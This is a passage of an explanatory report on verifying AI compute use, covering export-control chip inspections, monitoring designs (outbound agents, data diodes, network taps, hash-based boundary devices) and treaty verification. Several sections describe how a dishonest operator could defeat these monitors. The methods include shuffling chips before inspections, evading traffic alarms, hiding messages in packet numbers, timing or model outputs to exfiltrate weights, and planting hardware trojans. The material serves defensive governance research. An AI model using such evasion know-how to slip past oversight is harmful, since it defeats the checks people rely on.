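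A company could also move chips in before an inspection. Suppose it has declared 500 chips at each of two sites but has sold 500 of them. If inspectors visit the first site in March and the second in April, the company can truck the remaining 500 from one to the other. Inspectors who only count the chips would find nothing wrong at either site.

Unannounced visits to both sites on the same day would expose the trick. Checking the chips' signing keys would also expose it, even if the company knew the dates, because the same 500 keys would appear at both sites. With chips that cannot attest, inspectors would have to rely on serial numbers, which the company could change.

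The word "periodic" does not rule out surprise visits, so the department could probably schedule audits at random without a change to the act. Companies might object to the disruption, and a foreign government might not let American inspectors arrive without notice.

### The act's place in the defence bill

The act is now part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century. Eastland reports that Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, was the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, and that he gave it on 3 December. People familiar with the negotiations expected the complete package within days.

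The final text had apparently still not appeared by 6 December. Negotiators reportedly made minimal changes, but these could include shortening a one-year period to 180 days, so the March deadlines are only a guide.

The defence bill could also run into trouble for reasons unrelated to chips. Yeni Şafak's *Hegseth urges Congress to approve $1.5 trillion defense budget* describes disputes over the war with Iran and military cooperation with Israel. Twelve senators have asked congressional leaders to remove provisions on cooperation with Israel. A headline in Defense Daily's *Vought Says Reconciliation No Longer A Path* describes support for the bill as tenuous.

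If the bill fails, NVIDIA could still go ahead with its requirement for foreign neoclouds. But the requirement would only be company policy, which NVIDIA could relax once Congress lost interest.

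## Giving outside inspectors visibility without control

NVIDIA's agent sends reports outward and does not change the servers' settings. It is one of several ways to let an outsider see what is happening in a cluster without giving them control of it. Others range from an ordinary login to an in-person visit. These methods differ in how much the outsider learns, what a thief could do with the outsider's access, and how easily a dishonest operator could deceive the outsider.

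### Logins, gateways and reporting agents

With a read-only account on the management controller, an overseer can read temperatures, power use, firmware versions and event logs directly. But the operator has to allow outside connections to the controller, and a flaw like the one in IBM's controllers could give the account administrator privileges.

If the overseer instead goes through a gateway that fetches only approved readings, the overseer never has a controller password that someone could steal. An intruder who finds a flaw in the gateway's software may still be able to use the passwords the gateway holds.

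Some gateways check messages in hardware. Everfox's *High Speed Verifier Turnkey Datasheet* (2025) describes a device for passing data between networks. Software on each side handles the internet protocols, so only data in a simpler format crosses the middle of the device, where circuits check it. According to Everfox, no software has to be trusted to keep data from bypassing the check. An attacker who took over the software on the overseer's side would still have to get each message past the circuits. This helps only if the approved messages are harmless, since the circuits would pass a power-off command that someone had approved by mistake.

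With an outbound agent such as NVIDIA's, the overseer sends no requests, so the operator's firewall can block all incoming connections.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, tested an agent that determines only whether servers are training a model or running one. Servers that train a model together constantly exchange updates to it, while servers running a finished model exchange little data. On a test cluster of two servers with four A100 GPUs in total, training sent 1 to 3 gigabytes a second between the servers, while answering text queries sent about 10 kilobytes a second on average, at least 100,000 times less.

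The researchers set an alarm for traffic above 1 megabyte a second and tried to evade it with DiLoCo, a training method that exchanges updates much less often. DiLoCo cut total traffic by about 99 per cent, but its bursts of 150 to 200 megabytes a second still set off the alarm. Loading a finished model onto the servers also exceeded the limit, so an honest operator would need an exception. The bigger weakness is that the agent runs on the operator's own machines, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin call their version "trivially spoofable".

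### One-way links

An ordinary network connection carries acknowledgements in both directions even when all the useful data flows outward. A flaw in the program that handles them could give an attacker a way in.

A data diode is a link that can physically carry data in only one direction. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper by Cankaya from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes one made from optical fibre. The sending end has a laser but no light detector, and the receiving end has a detector but no laser. If the operator has the sending end and the overseer has the receiving end, an attacker who takes over the overseer's computer cannot send a command back, because the receiving end cannot produce a signal.

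Over a one-way link, the receiver cannot ask for lost data again, so the sender has to transmit everything more than once. The overseer also cannot send a nonce, so a signed answer from a chip might be an old recording. Cankaya's design has a second one-way link that carries the inspector's questions inward to an isolated auditing system, not to the servers. A one-way link also doesn't ensure that the data is true, since the operator can feed false readings into it.

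### Devices that observe traffic

An inspector can attach a network tap to a cable to copy the data passing through it. This provides evidence that the operator's software has not selected. On optical fibre, a splitter made of fused glass fibres, with no electronics, can divert part of the light to the tap.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues suggest placing taps between servers, or even between individual accelerators. The taps would record a random sample of the traffic, and trusted computers would compare it with the work the operator had declared. If an operator claimed to be running a chatbot but the sample contained training updates, the inspector would have found a violation. Tapping every connection between accelerators would require redesigning some of the hardware around them. The inspector would also need the keys to any encrypted traffic.

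Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a device for the boundary between a data centre and the outside world. It would let an inspector check the traffic without seeing it:

1. All data entering or leaving the data centre passes through the device.
2. The device computes a hash of each group of data packets and sends only the hashes to the inspector. The operator keeps the data.
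3. Later, the inspector picks some hashes at random, and the operator has to supply the matching data to an isolated checking facility.
4. The facility confirms that the data match the hashes and repeats the declared computation to see whether it gives the same output. The inspector learns only the result.

If the operator has misreported a fraction $f$ of the records, the chance that $k$ random checks include at least one of them is

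$$1-(1-f)^k$$

If one record in every thousand is false, 3,200 checks have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one false record. The number of checks needed does not depend on how much traffic there is.

A dishonest operator might hide messages inside permitted traffic, for example in the sequence numbers that label packets. The device therefore replaces these numbers with random ones. Either side could hide a message in the random numbers if it chose them alone, so the operator's computer and the inspector's each contribute one. Each first sends a hash that fixes its choice, and then both reveal their numbers, so neither can adjust its number after seeing the other's. The device combines the two by writing a 1 wherever their binary digits differ and a 0 elsewhere, so 0110 and 1011 give 1101. The device also holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, because their timing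 could carry a message too.

The hardest place to police is the text that the AI model itself produces. Repeating a computation on AI chips can give slightly different results, so the checking facility has to tolerate small deviations, and an operator could hide about 0.1 bits in each token. A cluster of 200,000 GPUs producing 2,000 tokens a second each could then leak

$$200{,}000\times2{,}000\times0.1=40\ \text{million bits per second}$$

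At that rate, a one-terabyte model could leave the data centre in 2.3 days in the worst case, where every GPU is fully busy and the operator controls every answer. Software that makes the computation exactly repeatable would prevent most of this leakage, and the Chinese company DeepSeek has published some. An operator who staged hardware failures to send a message could leak only about 1,000 bits a day.

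The boundary device makes it hard to get the results of a secret computation out of the building, but it does not directly detect a computation whose results stay inside. It also depends on the data centre having no other connection to the outside, such as a hidden radio. Cankaya and colleagues had simulated part of the design by June 2026 but had not tested the whole device. They expected a demonstration to cost about as much as a few months' work by a small team of engineers.

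### Inspection on site

An inspector in the building can count the accelerators, follow the cables and ask each chip to sign a nonce. This needs no remote connection, so there are no network credentials to steal. Scher and Thiergart point out that countries could begin physical inspections immediately, with security cameras to show whether chips leave between visits.

Baker and colleagues borrow several details from nuclear inspections. The cameras would show signs of any tampering, and inspectors would check them on site. Inspectors could also visit during construction to make sure the building has no hidden rooms. Representatives of the host country would accompany the inspectors throughout to guard against spying.

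### Six kinds of access compared

| Access | What the outsider learns | What a thief of the outsider's credentials could do | What a dishonest operator could fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only login on the management controller | Power, temperature, firmware versions and logs | Read the same data; control the server if the controller has a suitable flaw | Any reading, by altering the controller's firmware |
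| Gateway for approved requests | Only the approved readings | Read the same data; control would also require a flaw in the gateway | Any reading |
| Outbound agent | Inventory, use and, on some chips, signed evidence | Read stored reports, and perhaps submit false ones | Most readings, but not fresh signatures from missing chips |
| One-way link | The same kinds of report, without answers to new questions | Read reports, but send nothing back | Most readings, and old signed answers replayed as new |
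| Sealed traffic tap | Hashes or samples of traffic, and the results of later checks | Read the same data, and perhaps request checks | Little of what crosses the tapped cables, but work elsewhere stays hidden |
| On-site inspection | Which chips are present and how they are connected that day | Try to enter the building as an inspector | The usual state of the site, by moving chips before a visit |

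An overseer can combine these methods so that one covers another's weakness. For example, an operator could send daily readings over a one-way link, and an inspector could visit several times a year to request fresh signatures from the chips. The data centre would then need no permanent inbound connection.

### One service for 100 clusters

The table describes a single cluster, but an overseer might be responsible for many. Suppose there are 100 clusters, each with its own isolated management system and an independent 1 per cent chance each year that an intruder takes control. The expected loss is

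$$100\times0.01=1\ \text{cluster a year}$$

The chance of losing five or more in one year is about 0.3 per cent. The chance of losing all 100 is $0.01^{100}$, or $10^{-200}$.

Now suppose that a single remote service controls all 100 clusters and has the same 1 per cent chance of being compromised each year. The expected loss is still one cluster a year, but an intruder who compromises the service gets all 100 at once. Over ten years, the chance of this happening at least once is $1-0.99^{10}$, or nearly 10 per cent.

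A country that depends on these machines can repair one cluster while the other 99 keep working, but it may have no replacements if it loses all 100. The average does not reflect this difference.

Real clusters are not fully independent, because many of them run the same firmware. If there were a 0.1 per cent chance each year that someone used a shared flaw to enter every cluster at once, the chance of losing all 100 would rise from almost zero to 0.1 per cent, which is still a tenth of the risk from the shared service.

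With a read-only design, the service can only receive reports, so the same break-in would expose the records of 100 clusters but leave the clusters running. The records could help someone plan another attack, and the intruder might alter them to hide a violation or make an honest operator look guilty. These losses are serious, but the overseer can recover from them without rebuilding any servers.

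This advantage disappears if the service can also send software updates to its monitoring agents, because a thief could then send a malicious update to all 100 clusters. Baker and colleagues suggest keeping many monitoring devices off the internet, partly so that the inspecting country cannot easily send a message to many of them at once. Someone would have to carry updates into each building, which is slower but lets the operator examine them first.

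### Proposals for international agreements

The United Nations brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) calls computing power one of the most promising areas for checking what AI developers do. Researchers have since proposed several ways for rival countries to do this, but most of the technology is unfinished.

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification: security features in the chips, network taps, sensors that measure things such as power use, protection and rewards for whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Each layer is meant to provide separate evidence, so that a state that defeated one would still have to defeat the others. The methods that rely on people need the least preparation. Meta listed 529 contributors to its Llama 3 models, and any member of a similarly large group might report a violation. Automation could weaken these methods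 by reducing the number of people who need to know about a violation.

| Proposal | Main evidence | Stated readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart | Physical inspections, with technical checks added later | Inspections immediately; most technical checks need years of research |
| Baker and colleagues | Six layers, including taps and whistleblowers | People-based methods soonest; an operator could probably evade the technical ones until research advances |
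| Petrie and Aarne | Secure processor sealed in with the accelerator | Goal of large-scale use by 2027 |
| Cankaya and colleagues | Hashes of all traffic at the boundary | Demonstration possible within months; whole device untested |
| Sarbakysh and Moskvin | Amount of traffic between servers | Working software, but not secure against the operator |

The target date for secure processors looks unrealistic for new chips. Petrie and Aarne published their goal in April 2025 and estimated that chips with built-in processors would take 3.7 years at the fastest to displace older ones. Even if manufacturers had started at once, that would have taken until the end of 2028.

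*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from the University of Oxford, concludes that countries could verify compliance with rules on AI development in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. One scheme would need special-purpose devices in the data centres and a separate facility, verified by both sides, that could check confidential data without revealing it.

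Ansari concluded in April 2026 that the mechanisms treaties need most, such as trustworthy meters inside chips, are the least mature. Taps are further along, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin mention physical prototypes from two groups, Ulyssean and Amodo. A prototype shows that a device can copy and analyse traffic, but resisting a government determined to deceive it is much harder.

Taps and sensors also miss undeclared data centres. Baker and colleagues would look for hidden clusters by tracking random samples of chips from manufacture to destruction, and by using intelligence and whistleblowers.

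The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, recommends that the US government use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. It makes sense to start before there is an agreement, because the devices would take time to develop and both countries would need time to examine them.

### A device that two rivals can trust

Suppose the United States and China agree to put taps in each other's data centres. If the United States makes the taps for China's data centres, China may fear that they copy its models or sabotage its machines. If China makes them instead, the United States may fear that they report false hashes.

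Examining a finished chip does not establish that it can be trusted. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can hide a flaw by changing the chemical treatment of parts of the silicon, without adding a component or altering the layout. Even an electron microscope would have difficulty detecting the change. Cankaya notes that nuclear arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and failed with anything more complex than extremely simple chips.

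Baker and colleagues suggest that rivals use the same published design, keep it as simple as possible and perhaps develop it together. An open design lets both sides look for mistakes and deliberate weaknesses, but it does not show that a particular device follows the design. To check that, each side could send people to oversee manufacture and assembly, scan the finished devices and take a random sample apart.

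Random inspection works best against widespread tampering. Suppose the inspecting country delivers 100 taps, and the host country takes apart 50 at random and installs the rest. If five contain a hidden transmitter, the chance that all five escape inspection is about 3 per cent. If only one does, it has a 50 per cent chance of escaping, and a single transmitter may be enough for spying.

Cankaya and colleagues try to avoid the need for a shared trusted chip. In their design, the inspector's processor computes the hashes, and a splitter gives the operator a copy of everything the processor sends out. The operator computes the same hashes from its own record of the traffic, so it would notice any extra data in the output.

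The inspector's processor might hide a message in the colour or timing of its light. To prevent this, the operator's equipment converts the signal to electricity and resends it as new light at times the operator chooses. A second splitter lets the inspector check that the operator has not changed the hashes. Each side has to trust only its own processors, and both can inspect the splitters, which contain no logic. The inspector's device could still leak one bit by deliberately failing, so Cankaya recommends agreeing on a maximum number of faults.

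Both approaches depend on guarding the equipment after installation. Cankaya suggests monitoring the building continuously and inspecting randomly chosen parts. Ansari considers it enough for tampering to leave visible signs, as in nuclear inspections.

### Detecting a violation without stopping it

A read-only design such as a tap might record a prohibited training run but cannot halt it, and the model may already exist by the time inspectors check the record. This is the main argument for chips that enforce rules themselves. Petrie and colleagues point out that terrorists may not care about being punished afterward and that a powerful state may be able to resist punishment.

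The reply is that inspectors can deter most violations without being able to block them. Cankaya bases this argument on work in cryptography about adversaries who want to cheat without being caught. If $p$ is the chance of detection, $C$ the cost of being caught and $G$ the gain from cheating, a rational state will not cheat when

$$p\times C>G$$

If the state would lose five times as much from being caught as it hopes to gain from cheating, any chance of detection above 20 per cent is enough to deter it. Repeated random checks raise that chance, because the inspectors need to succeed only once. Training a leading model can take thousands of chips several months, so frequent checks could reveal the run before it finished. They would be too slow, however, to stop the theft of a finished model in two or three days.

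Deterrence works only if other countries act on what the inspectors find. A mismatched hash could result from cheating or from a random memory error. Cankaya therefore proposes that the parties agree beforehand on a series of increasingly intrusive investigations that must end in a finding of either error or deliberate cheating.

A political objection is harder to answer. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends that the United States and China delay superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, until 2040. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman replies that monitoring can help show whether a country has broken the agreement but gives the country no reason to stay in it as leaders, technology and relative power change. Friedman also says that the plan calls for covering about 99 per cent of the world's AI computing power, though many of the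 necessary systems do not exist.

Chips that stop working without permission would give a country a reason to stay in an agreement, because it could lose the use of its hardware if it left. For the same reason, a powerful country would probably refuse to install them. Rivals are more likely to accept read-only monitoring because they would give up much less, but governments would have to respond to violations themselves.

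Baker and colleagues describe a compromise in which chips need regularly renewed licences, but the country that owns them issues the licences itself, using a small number of known chips. Inspectors monitor all communication with those licensing chips, so they can see every licence request but have no power to refuse one. A secret cluster would have to reveal itself by requesting licences or stop working. The country would need to keep spare licensing chips in secure places in case someone destroyed the others.
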